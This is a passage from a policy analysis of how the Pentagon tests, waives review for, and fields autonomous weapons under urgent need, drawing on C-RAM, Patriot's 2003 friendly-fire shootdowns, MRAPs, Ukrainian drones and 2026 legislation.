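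Limits on place, time and type of target can reduce the harm from a fault much more than they reduce the benefit. Suppose the crew blocks the gun from firing towards the town or along the helicopter route. The gun might then prevent 3 casualties a month instead of 4, while the harm from a fault drops from 10 to 2. Early use is then better even if *q* is 0.5, since the expected harm is only 1. At the airport, the crew could switch the gun on only at night, when few aircraft are flying. If that cuts the number of harmless objects from 500 a day to 5, mistakes become a hundred times rarer even though the gun's error rate is the same.

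The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends making such limits official through task-based certification. Testers approve a system only for the tasks it has shown it can do, much as human operators earn their qualifications in stages. Testers might first approve the gun for use against small drones approaching over the northern fence at night. Friendly aircraft would stay out of that area while the gun was on.

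Software can enforce some of the limits. In runtime assurance, a separate program monitors the weapon and can override it or put it into a safe state. The program follows fixed rules, so engineers can test it more easily than software that has learned from examples. It could reliably stop the gun from turning towards the town, but it would need better information than the gun has to tell a medical helicopter from an attack drone. The guidebook also warns that engineers find it hard to define where safe operation ends when many conditions matter at once.

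The crew can learn a lot by running the gun without authority to fire. The software tracks whatever flies past and records what it would have shot at, while people defend the base by other means. Beside the busy airport, the gun would track almost 3,000 harmless objects in six days, enough to support an error rate below 1 in 1,000 if it made no mistakes. Tracking that many at the remote base would take about 600 days. The evidence would be somewhat weaker than that, because the same helicopters may fly the same route every day. Because the gun does not fire, the enemy has no reason to change tactics, and the test does not show whether debris from one drone would confuse the radar when the next arrives. Commanders may also find it hard to leave the gun silent during a heavy attack.

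Close monitoring of the gun in use can catch faults that the trials missed. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to support such monitoring, for example with automatic alerts and ways to disengage a system or return it to an earlier version or a safer mode. They must also enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in what the sensors receive. The guidebook adds regular attempts by friendly teams to make the weapon fail, and charts of wrong decisions and other failures over time. A decline in failures is encouraging, but most of the models that engineers use to project the trend do not account for a change of environment.

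Monitoring can change the choice between early use and delay. In the earlier unfavourable case (*b* = 4, *k* = 10 and *q* = 0.5), if full testing takes six months and nobody would notice a fault during that time, early use causes an average of 6 more casualties than it prevents. If the crew would notice a fault after one month and withdraw the gun, early use prevents an average of 9 more casualties than it causes. This advantage disappears if finding the fault takes four months.

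The army should therefore decide in advance what would make it withdraw the gun. The manual requires programme managers to set criteria for further testing after fielding, but lets them choose what those are. While the gun runs at the airport without authority to fire, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about one mistake every two days. At that rate, four or more mistakes in two days would happen only about 2 per cent of the time, so that many would be a good reason to stop and investigate. When the gun is live, the army should return it to manual control after a single attempt to engage a friendly aircraft.

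A fixed end date also helps, because a commander who has relied on the gun for weeks will be reluctant to give it up. But a withdrawal rule does little against a fault that is first discovered when the gun shoots down an airliner. To guard against such a fault, the crew has to keep the gun and airliners apart from the start.

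## Weapons rushed into use or moved to new roles

Armed forces have several times put equipment into service before they finished testing it, or given an old weapon a job it was not designed for. The best-documented cases are American, from Iraq and Afghanistan. They all began before the Pentagon first issued the Directive in 2012, so none started with a waiver under it, but the people involved faced much the same choice as the commander with the air-base gun.

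### A ship's gun against mortar shells

In June 2004 the coalition's military headquarters in Iraq sent an urgent request for protection against the rockets and mortars that insurgents were firing into its bases. The response was the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar system, or C-RAM. Its radars detect an incoming round and predict where it will land, and alarms warn people there to take cover. At some bases, a land version of the navy's Phalanx gun also fires at the round to destroy it. According to the Pentagon testing office's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, from its report for fiscal year 2006, the warning equipment reached Iraq in February 2005. The gun reached one base that May, 11 months after the request.

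This was possible because most of the gun already existed. In a 2007 briefing, its maker, Raytheon, said the gun mount shared 99.9 per cent of its hardware with the naval version. The naval gun had also proved able to hit 155-millimetre artillery shells, according to StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2005). Engineers changed the software so that the gun would detect smaller objects, such as 82-millimetre mortar shells, and linked it to a radar that tracks mortar fire.

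Rounds that miss at sea fall into the water, but at a base on land they could come down on soldiers or a nearby town. The naval gun fires solid tungsten rounds, while the land version fires explosive ones that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx* attributes the change to the need to protect civilians and friendly troops.

The new ammunition did not remove the danger to friendly aircraft. C-RAM units still had to combine information about aircraft and incoming fire so that a base commander could shoot at shells without hitting a helicopter. The testing office found that units were still relying on improvised organisation and tactics developed during demonstrations and in Iraq. Raytheon's briefing lists the gun's connection to a base's identification radar or command system as optional, and describes a mode in which the gun finds and engages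 incoming targets by itself. This is what Raytheon was offering in 2007, and the army may have run its guns in Iraq more cautiously.

The army shortened the testing but did not skip it. The testing office judged the army's rapid tests effective and called the deployment "a good model" for urgent purchases. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)* (2011), an entry in the army's weapons handbook, dates the validation test to the first half of 2005. The first warning equipment and the first gun reached troops in the same months.

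The testing office also found the system "very effective in reducing casualties". At the time, however, seven bases had the warning equipment and only one had the gun, so much of the benefit may have come from the alarms, which carry no risk of shooting down a friendly aircraft. The assessment gives no figures for shells destroyed, shells missed or close calls with aircraft. Even an error-free record at one base would be weak evidence about rare errors.

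Nor does success against mortar shells show that the gun could tell a drone from a friendly aircraft.

### Patriot and the two friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system has mistaken aircraft for missiles. The US Army fielded it in the 1980s to shoot down aircraft, and later used it mainly against ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how this happened. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

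Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, and the army at first told crews not to use it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles came too fast for the semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the army came out of the war trusting the automatic mode.

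That new use was urgent in 1991, but by the invasion of Iraq in 2003 it was routine, and the army had had 12 years to examine it.

In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defense secretary. But crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

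*The Tornado.* In the early hours of March 23, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew fired, and both people on board died. The British board of inquiry, whose findings appear in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing causes:

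- The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, did not answer. It had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.
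- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- Training had taught the crew to react quickly and trust the system. It had not concentrated on recognising false alarms.

The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at under ten seconds. That would have let the crew do little except accept or reject the software's answer, whereas a minute would have allowed a few checks.

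An American inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board also found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes.

On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot. Accounts of the cause differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives the military's version, in which the crews of two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each crew's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch.

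In Hawley's 2017 account, commanders had put the Patriot launchers on standby after the Tornado accident so that someone could take a second look before they fired. Then a false missile track appeared, which investigators later attributed to radar interference, and an officer at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile at the end of the track and homed in on the jet instead.

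If Hawley is right, the army's new safeguard failed because an officer did not know or remember how it interacted with the automatic mode. If the military's summary is right instead, three groups of operators checked the same mistake and confirmed it. In both accounts, involving more people than a single crew did not help.

Hawley's 2007 report describes operational tests that had revealed the classification problem before the war, but the army did not fully correct it in later software or teach crews about it. Evaluators commonly dismissed problems with operators' performance as training issues to fix later, and in most cases nobody fixed them. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened some of the skills operators needed to keep track of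 everything in the air.

The shootdowns also show how a low error rate can still lead to frequent mistakes, as with the gun beside the busy airport. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and the Defense Science Board thought Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Two fatal mistakes in millions of observations would be a tiny error rate, but they made up 18 per cent of the American Patriot units' 11 engagements.

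After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred the units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. The ban protected friendly aircraft, but ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, and it was fortunate that no more came.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the army revised the software. Soldiers testing the new version still "shot down" friendly aircraft far too often, according to Hawley. The request for a conditional release of the software mostly left out these problems, although such a release protects troops only if someone honestly lists what is missing. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has since noted that a proper evaluation of a Patriot battalion needs simulators that present it with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft.

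No one can tell how many of the 2003 failures better testing would have prevented. Range tests might have exposed the broad criteria for identifying missiles, but probably not the missing radio equipment. Patriot's designers also built it for heavy missile attacks, in which a slower, more cautious crew might have let missiles through.

Air defences still hit friendly aircraft. According to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American jets in March 2026 during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement does not identify the weapon or the cause, so the incident is not evidence about automation in particular.

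### Armoured vehicles that went to war during their tests

The Pentagon bought mine-resistant, ambush-protected vehicles (MRAPs) when roadside bombs were causing about 75 per cent of American casualties in Iraq and Afghanistan. These heavily armoured trucks have V-shaped hulls that deflect explosions from below. Although MRAPs do not select targets, they are a useful comparison because the Pentagon tested them while sending them to war, and auditors followed the results closely.

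Sullivan (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programmes for Congress, gives most of the timeline:

| Date | What happened | Vehicles built |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Marine commanders ask for better-protected vehicles | 0 |
| November 2006 | The Marine Corps awards a first contract | 0 |
| February 2007 | The first vehicles arrive | 10 |
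| March 2007 | Developmental testing begins | 29 |
| October 2007 | Operational testing begins, and the first vehicles are ready for operations | 1,278 |
| June 2008 | Operational testing ends | 9,946 |

Testing caused little of the early delay. Of the 33 months between the request and the first operational capability, 21 passed before the first contract. The Marine Corps first responded to the request by choosing Humvees with extra armour, while commanders kept asking for something stronger.

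The programme kept the required tests but changed their order, in effect deferring part of the testing. Engineers first blast-tested and drove a few vehicles from each manufacturer to find out which designs protected their crews. Longer endurance tests and more demanding blast tests came later. The Pentagon ordered thousands of vehicles before operational testing began, and thousands more before it ended.

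The early tests did screen out some bad designs. GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008) reports that the first phase revealed multiple problems in vehicles from two manufacturers. The government had already ordered more than 100 of these vehicles, but never sent them to troops as MRAPs. The loss was small for a programme that had cost about $22.7 billion by 2009.

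Other defects appeared later. The testing office's *Mine Resistant Ambush Protected (MRAP) Vehicles*, from its 2008 report, found that all six variants gave the required protection, but two were unsuitable for operations, mainly because they broke down too often. The army's evaluators rated all six suitable with limitations. The testing office accepted that operational need had made the hurried approach necessary, but pointed out that it left little chance to improve the designs before troops used them.

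The vehicles were also prone to roll over, because the hull that protected the crew from bombs sat high off the ground. *Officials Strive to Reduce Preventable MRAP Accidents* (Miles, 2008) reported 78 accidents by July 2008, when almost 10,000 MRAPs were in use. Of these accidents, 43 involved rollovers and five were fatal. The tall vehicles also caught on low power lines in Iraqi towns, which gave some crew members electric shocks.

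Engineers had known about the rollover risk from the start, and drivers received special training before driving the vehicles, but the military was still revising its training and working on design changes more than a year after the first deliveries. Rollovers fell from ten in April 2008 to three in June. The drop is encouraging, but it covers only three months and may be partly due to the end of the rainy season, which had softened roadsides.

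The move to Afghanistan was closer to a new use. Navistar's MaxxPro had passed its operational tests, and the Pentagon bought a smaller, lighter version, the Dash, for better mobility. In tests in December 2009, the Dash could not cross off-road terrain like Afghanistan's, and DOT&E rated it ineffective for the war there. DOT&E later reported that a new suspension had solved the problem by the next tests, in June 2011. The Pentagon also bought 250 ambulances based on the Dash. DOT&E found that they had too little room for patients on stretchers and rated them neither effective nor suitable.

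Nobody knows how many lives MRAPs saved. According to *Pentagon lowers the estimate of lives saved by MRAPs*, the military first claimed as many as 40,000. A year later, newly released data put the figure for Afghanistan at just over 2,000, and a senior official admitted that the earlier number was too high. Robert Gates, the defense secretary who had pushed the programme through, told critics that no one could calculate the number but that it was certainly in the thousands.

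Breaking Defense's *The Great MRAP Debate* (2012) quotes another official comparison, in which troops were 14 times more likely to survive an explosion in an MRAP than in a Humvee.

The economists Rohlfs and Sullivan compared total casualties in units with different vehicles and reached a much less favourable result. In an essay quoted in Inside Defense's *MRAP Money*, they estimated that infantry units saved one life for every seven vehicles with medium armour. Heavily armoured vehicles such as MRAPs cost about three times as much and, in their data, saved no more lives than medium-armoured ones. The Pentagon disputed this, citing classified data that the economists had not seen.

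The dispute is partly about what to count. A critic had suggested comparing deaths per attack, but Rohlfs and Sullivan replied that this ignores how vehicles change the attacks themselves. GAO had observed that when the Pentagon added armour to Humvees, insurgents built bigger bombs and used charges that could penetrate it. But units with heavier vehicles may also have had more dangerous missions, which would make the vehicles look worse than they were unless the economists fully allowed for it.

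The programme seems to have been a reasonable risk even on the lower official estimate, at least compared with leaving troops in lightly armoured vehicles. It is less certain that it was better than buying many more medium vehicles. The Pentagon applied lessons from the programme when it bought a lighter MRAP for Afghanistan, the M-ATV, and GAO found no major problems in that vehicle's testing or early use.

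This record supports putting off some tests, but it is easy to apply too broadly to autonomous weapons. A few explosions on a test range could show whether an MRAP protected its crew, which was its most important property. One of the most important properties of a gun that selects its own targets is whether it avoids friendly and civilian aircraft, and a few trials reveal little about that. The people in an MRAP also got most of its benefit and bore most of the risk from its faults, whereas the gun might endanger people it does not protect.

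### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Ukraine has had far less time for testing than the Pentagon had with MRAPs. Its wartime rules let the defence ministry admit a weapon for use through a shorter procedure, without first completing the full trials that normally precede formal adoption. Manufacturers then modify the weapons as units report problems from the front.

One result is the spread of small attack drones that guide themselves in the last part of flight. Russian jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot as the drone descends towards its target. New software lets the pilot select a vehicle on the screen, and the drone then follows the vehicle's image without further commands. Under the American definition, the drone is still semi-autonomous.

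Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. An improvement that large would be hard to explain by luck, and it means a unit needs far fewer drones per target. But the figures come from combat, not a controlled trial. Pilots choose when to use the software, so some of the improvement may come from their choosing clearer targets or better weather.

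A commander also needs to know how often drones hit the wrong target, which the hit rate alone does not show. If smoke or trees briefly hide the target, the software may lock on to something else nearby. If the link is down, the pilot may never see what the drone hit unless another drone is watching. Feedback from the front is therefore better at revealing drones that miss than drones that hit the wrong vehicle.

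The comparison with the air-base gun is also limited because a drone that follows a tank across an evacuated battlefield endangers fewer bystanders than a gun beside an airport. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Ukraine must still carry out the legal review required by Article 36 of the protocol.

### The American counter-drone orders of 2026

In January 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General issued *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, an advisory on weaknesses in the protection of bases in the United States and its territories. Hegseth's order of September 28, which the department released on October 2, was partly meant to speed up the response.

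The order leaves the Directive's tests in place. Besides the interim approvals and the limit on repeated safety reviews, Vincent describes three measures:

- The counter-drone task force, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, will keep a shared store of technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures for use in weapon safety reviews.
- Officials will set up a single process for approving software and network connections across the department. It should take days or weeks instead of months, but only for systems that have already been tested and validated.
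- The department's chief information officer has 30 days to review how its components request radio frequencies, and to recommend ways of getting approvals faster.

The shared store could be the most useful of these for a base commander. If one base discovers that its gun confuses drones with helicopters, others with the same gun could find out before they use it. Patriot crews in 2003 would have benefited from something similar. But a hazard assessment from a remote base could falsely reassure a base near an airport, so the store needs to record where and how each weapon was used.

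The faster software approvals would help less with the commander's main problem, because permission to connect the gun to a military network does not show that the gun can tell a drone from a helicopter.

The corrected copy of November 5 no longer mentions the deputy general counsel who was to help coordinate a fielding review. According to Vincent, this lawyer served the office that manages the Pentagon's drone and counter-drone programmes, and under the earlier text was also to keep legal support "consistent, timely, and effective".

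The correction therefore concerns who handles legal work, and Vincent reports no change to the testing requirements. The Pentagon did not immediately explain it.

The task force also receives the reports of a "risk of inaction". These reports could be valuable because the harm from waiting is easy to overlook when nobody records it. But to judge whether faster approvals are working, the task force would also need to know about malfunctions, mistaken engagements and near misses involving the weapons that officials approved.

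It is too early to know how the orders will turn out. In April 2026 the inspector general announced an evaluation of how the military services were following the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons. In June, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026), the focus changed to whether the systems can work together. The 2003 case of the isolated Patriot battery shows why that matters too, but the new evaluation may provide less evidence on whether the services are testing these weapons properly.

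## Whether urgency becomes a way around oversight

The counter-drone orders of 2026 treat delay as the main danger, but critics of the Directive fear that officials will call a need urgent whenever the Pentagon's review of an autonomous weapon gets in their way. The arguments for and against the exception each rest on four premises, all open to challenge.

### The case for an exception

Delay gets people killed, because an enemy keeps attacking while officials review a weapon. However, a waiver may not remove the main delay. With MRAPs, most of the wait for the first usable vehicles came before anyone signed a contract. A waiver under the Directive skips only the senior review, so it saves no time if a base is still waiting for ammunition, software or a trained crew. If the weapon has a hidden fault, using it early may also get people killed. An official who asks for a waiver should therefore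 be able to say how many days the review would take.

*Threats can change faster than weapons can be tested.* Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that forces in Ukraine adapt their drones, software and jamming within days. Engineers improve an AI model in service by retraining it on recent data from the front, but testing the retrained model can take longer than building the next one, so reviewers may be examining a version that nobody uses any more. Wood and Hamilton still do not want to curtail the review. They warn that small changes to the training data can alter a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to interpret, and that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them fatal. Rapid change is also a reason for more testing, because a weapon's old test results prove less the faster it changes.

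The senior official who answers for the decision is the Deputy Secretary, a Senate-confirmed civilian who can weigh the danger to one base against the risk to airliners or to relations with the host country. But officials can only answer for decisions that other people know about. The Deputy Secretary also depends on what the requesting official chooses to pass on, and a request can leave out a great deal, as the army's request to release new Patriot software did.

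*The law still binds every attack.* No waiver makes it lawful to fire at an airliner. For someone who sees the senior review as an extra layer on top of the law, this is the most reassuring premise, but a commander needs facts to apply the law, and tests supply many of them. Nobody can judge whether the expected harm to a town is excessive without some idea of how often the gun's rounds land there. The law also permits honest mistakes, so a commander who reasonably believed that the gun could distinguish a medical helicopter from a drone may have broken no rule if the gun shoots the helicopter down.

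These premises are good reasons to let someone act before a review is complete. They don't justify leaving the permission without an end date, or leaving a requirement for written reasons out of the Directive. Setting an end date and writing down the reasons would each take no more than a few minutes.

### The case against

The first complaint is that the Directive does not define urgent military need, so a threat that lasts for years can count as urgent throughout. The procurement rules do define a joint urgent operational need, broadly enough to cover an immediate drone attack on a base. That weakens the possible defense that nobody can list every emergency in advance and that a narrow definition might exclude a real one.

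Critics also object that the people who judge the need are the people who want the weapon. One of the four officials who may request a waiver runs the Pentagon's purchasing, and another, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, is the natural channel for commanders' requests. Defenders reply that the Deputy Secretary makes the decision, and that people with no stake in the fighting often know too little about the threat. That is fair, but the Deputy Secretary is also responsible for how fast the department fields new weapons. In the counter-drone programme, Hegseth has told officials to record delays as a risk, which gives officials with doubts another reason not to raise them.

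The Pentagon has good reason to withhold the details of a waiver. Announcing that it had sent a gun to a named base without reviewing the gun's unattended mode, for example, would tell the enemy where to look for weaknesses. But that risk is a poor reason to withhold the number of waivers granted each year.

The remaining premise is that temporary permission becomes normal practice. Patriot's automatic mode, an emergency measure in 1991, was routine by 2003. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. A weapon looks safer after each month without an incident, and it stays in use unless someone makes and defends a decision to withdraw it.

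Defenders can answer that familiarity is sometimes justified, because use produces evidence, as it did with the GBU-12 bomb. But a unit learns little about rare errors from months without incident, and even less if it does not record near misses. The complaint about familiarity seems the most serious of the four, since it would still apply if every waiver request were honest and every emergency real.

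### The objections of Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic

Human Rights Watch and Harvard's International Human Rights Clinic reviewed the Directive within weeks of its release in January 2023 and counted the waiver among its "significant loopholes". They were particularly concerned about weapons that select people as targets. The Directive requires senior review of such weapons rather than forbidding them, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review, so in an emergency the Pentagon could field one without the reviewers' approval. The two groups accepted that an exemption "may be legitimate" for defences that intercept incoming attacks and fire only at materiel.

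They also objected to a change in the definition of an unintended engagement. In 2012 the term covered any use of force that *damaged* people or objects the operators had not meant to target, but since 2023 it has covered the use of force *against* them. If the air-base gun fires at a real attack drone, misses, and hits a house, that is an unintended engagement under the old wording. It may not be under the new wording, because the gun was not firing at the house. Weapon safety rules and the law of war still cover the house, but the Directive is meant to make unintended engagements rarer, and a narrower definition could reduce what its tests check for.

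A Pentagon official told civil-society groups at a briefing that the department had meant to broaden the definition to cover anything a weapon targets that it wasn't designed to target. That would be a sensible aim, and the department could have achieved it by keeping both meanings in the text.

Horowitz gives the critics a more general answer when he describes the senior review as a simple checklist. If he is right, a waiver removes a second check and leaves the main safeguards in place. But if sound weapons pass the review easily, there is also less reason to have a waiver. A request to skip an easy review should make the Deputy Secretary wonder what the reviewers would have found. The best answer to this objection is that even an easy review takes time when three busy officials have to sign it.

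The two groups ultimately want more than a tighter waiver. They call for a treaty and national law that would prohibit weapons that select targets without meaningful human control and all autonomous weapons that target people. An emergency would not lift such a ban. The US government opposes a ban. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. That may well be true of some weapons, but finding out which ones requires testing them, so the argument does not support fielding weapons before they are tested.

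### What is known about reviews and waivers

In March 2019, more than six years after the Directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to Human Rights Watch. The Deputy Secretary had therefore probably granted no waivers, since there were no required reviews to waive. But the spokesperson might have described a weapon with a waiver as one that was not "required" to undergo review.

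Officials have since said less. When civil-society groups asked in January 2023 whether any weapon had gone through the review, an official declined to discuss individual weapons but said the department was "constantly having conversations" about which ones should. Later that year, a spokesperson gave DefenseScoop a similar answer. The International Human Rights Clinic wrote in 2023 that, although there was little transparency, the department appeared never to have used the review. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not publicly confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons.

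These refusals should not change anyone's estimate of how many waivers there have been, because an official who never discusses individual weapons will give the same answer whether there were none or ten. The 2019 statement is better evidence, because a spokesperson could not honestly have made it if several weapons had gone through the review.

An absence of reviews would not show whether the review process works. The armed forces may have needed only exempt weapons, such as supervised guns that defend bases. Developers may have kept a person in charge of choosing targets to avoid the review, in which case the policy would have influenced their designs without a review taking place. Officials may also have avoided the review without needing a waiver, by wrongly classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous or deciding that a new use fell within an old approval. Human Rights Watch asked for clarity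 about who decides whether a weapon needs review, and that decision may matter more than the waiver.

Even a complete public list of waivers would leave out the supervised air-base gun, which probably needs none to fire at attacking drones.

### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

Congress knows more than the public does. The Congressional Research Service lists three reporting duties, each from a different year's defence act:

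- The Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the Directive, and explain the reasons (section 251 of the act for fiscal 2024).
- The Secretary must send them a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029 (section 1066, fiscal 2025).
- The Secretary must notify them of any waiver under the Directive (section 1061, fiscal 2026).

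The duty to report changes applies to the update that the president ordered in June 2026. If the Pentagon has already issued an unpublished new version, it should have told the committees within a month.

The duty to report waivers is now section 130g of Title 10. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the text as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The Secretary must give written notice within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must include the rationale, a description of the weapon or technology, and the waiver's "anticipated duration". It must be unclassified, though the Secretary may add a classified annex. Section 1061 also extends the yearly report to cover legal reviews.

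The duty to report waivers to Congress fixes part of the problem with paragraph 4.2. The Directive still does not require the Deputy Secretary to give reasons, but someone must now give Congress written reasons and an estimate of how long the waiver will last. The duty also covers "any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot avoid it by reissuing the policy under another number.

However, the committees are notified only after the decision, so a waiver for three weeks of attacks could begin and end before they learn of it. Section 130g does not make a waiver lapse when its anticipated duration ends. A waiver does not need the committees' approval, although members who dislike it can hold hearings or restrict funding. An unclassified notice is easier to discuss in public than a secret one, but the Secretary does not have to publish it.

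The duty to notify Congress also applies only to waivers. An official who decides that a weapon is exempt, or that nobody has modified it, does not have to send a notice. The Pentagon could therefore reduce the number of notices by widening the exempt classes in the next version of the Directive. It would have to report that change once, under section 251, but would not have to notify Congress each time a commander relied on the wider exemption.

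### The Coons–Reed bill

In June 2026 the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put a review of autonomous weapons into law. The bill differs from the Directive in several ways that matter in an emergency.

| | The Directive (2023) | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a weapon before fielding | Three senior officials | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, after consulting the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
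| How long the approval lasts | No set period | Three years |
| What officials can waive | The senior review | The updated legal review before fielding |
| Who can waive it | The Deputy Secretary | The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Condition | Urgent military need | Deployment "in response to real-world conflict or for compelling national interest" |

The bill has no clause on urgent military need or urgent operational need. Even in an emergency, the Under Secretary would have to verify that operators can exercise human judgement, that safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, and that someone will monitor the weapon.

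The bill would allow only the final legal review to be skipped. This nearly reverses the 2012 rule, which let the Deputy Secretary waive the senior review but not the legal review. The choice is odd because lawyers can often finish in days once they have the facts (the target for counter-drone weapons is 10 days), whereas tests can take months. The drafters may have thought that the preliminary legal review, which the bill requires before prototyping, would be enough for a while. But lawyers do that review before anyone has test results, so they cannot yet know how the finished weapon behaves.

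As written, this waiver also has no maximum length. The Under Secretary may "temporarily waive" the updated review "for longer than one year". Perhaps the drafters meant "no longer than one year", which would be a useful limit. The conditions are loose too, since a "real-world conflict" may last a decade and a "compelling national interest" need not involve any fighting.

The same Under Secretary would review the weapon and decide whether to waive part of the review. Congress might not hear about a waiver promptly, because section 130g covers waivers under the Directive and this one would be under a statute. The bill requires a yearly report on how the department administers the new law, but does not list waivers among the report's contents.

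#### Weapons already in service

At present, a weapon can pass review once and serve for decades. The three-year limit is the bill's main protection against permissions that never end. A weapon that officials approved or exempted under the Directive would need a new review, "as if it had not been deployed", once it had no valid verification.

The bill does less about new uses. Before fielding, the Under Secretary must verify that a monitoring regime will "identify and address" changes in the weapon's surroundings, its data inputs and its use. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing, a duty that closely follows paragraph 3.d of the Directive. The bill does not specify who should act when monitoring shows that a unit has found a new use, or how quickly. A munition verified for use against radars would keep its verification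 until the three years ran out, even if a commander sent it after trucks in a town. A modified weapon would also count as verified if it were a "substantially similar variant", so officials would still have to argue about what counts as a variant, as they do under the Directive.

The air-base gun would mostly fall outside the bill. The bill exempts operator-supervised weapons that fire at materiel to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks, and unlike the Directive, it does not require them to be defending a base or a crewed vehicle. Under the Directive, an exempt weapon still has to meet the testing rules in Section 3, but the bill's testing rules apply only to systems covered by its general policy, which excludes exempt weapons. The Directive's rules would still apply to the gun, but the Pentagon could drop them without breaking the new law.

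If the commander wanted to leave the gun unattended, another exemption might apply. It covers weapons that no operator monitors continuously, provided that the Secretary has reviewed the weapon and found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives under continuous human supervision. The Secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days. Any of the committees can object, which gives Congress a veto that it does not have over waivers today. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) says this exemption covers weapons with continuous supervision, but the text applies to weapons without it. The test is demanding, and the 30-day wait makes the exemption useless against an attack tonight.

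### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The Senate Armed Services Committee included much of this in its June draft of the annual defence bill. Liang reports that the committee's text largely follows the Coons–Reed bill and borrows heavily from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Small Wars Journal (2026) credits Kelly with the provision that writes the Directive into law.

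According to Just Security, section 1647 of the draft requires a review of a weapon's design, a similar review before fielding and an updated legal review. Operators must be able to supervise the weapon and to intervene or end its use of force. Section 1653 requires regulations to keep every use of force under a clear and accountable human chain of command.

The committee added what a summary quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) calls "a centralized incident reporting repository", which the Coons–Reed bill lacks. Liang says it would track system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the army had kept such a record after 1991, the anecdotal reports of Patriot's near misses with friendly aircraft might have become evidence that someone was required to respond to.

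The committee also rejected one emergency exception. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement, but would let the Secretary waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" if the weapon's error rate was no higher than a human operator's. According to Just Security, the committee adopted the ban without the waiver. This rule is stricter, but it governs what weapons may do and not how officials review them, so a weapon could comply and still reach the field before it has been properly tested.

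Section 1524 of the House version instead orders the Pentagon to update the Directive and lists subjects the update must cover, including testing, training, human intervention and accountability. Section 1502 would set up a programme for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Because the Pentagon would write the rules itself, it would have more freedom to decide when an urgent need excuses a review, and it could change the rules again without a vote in Congress.

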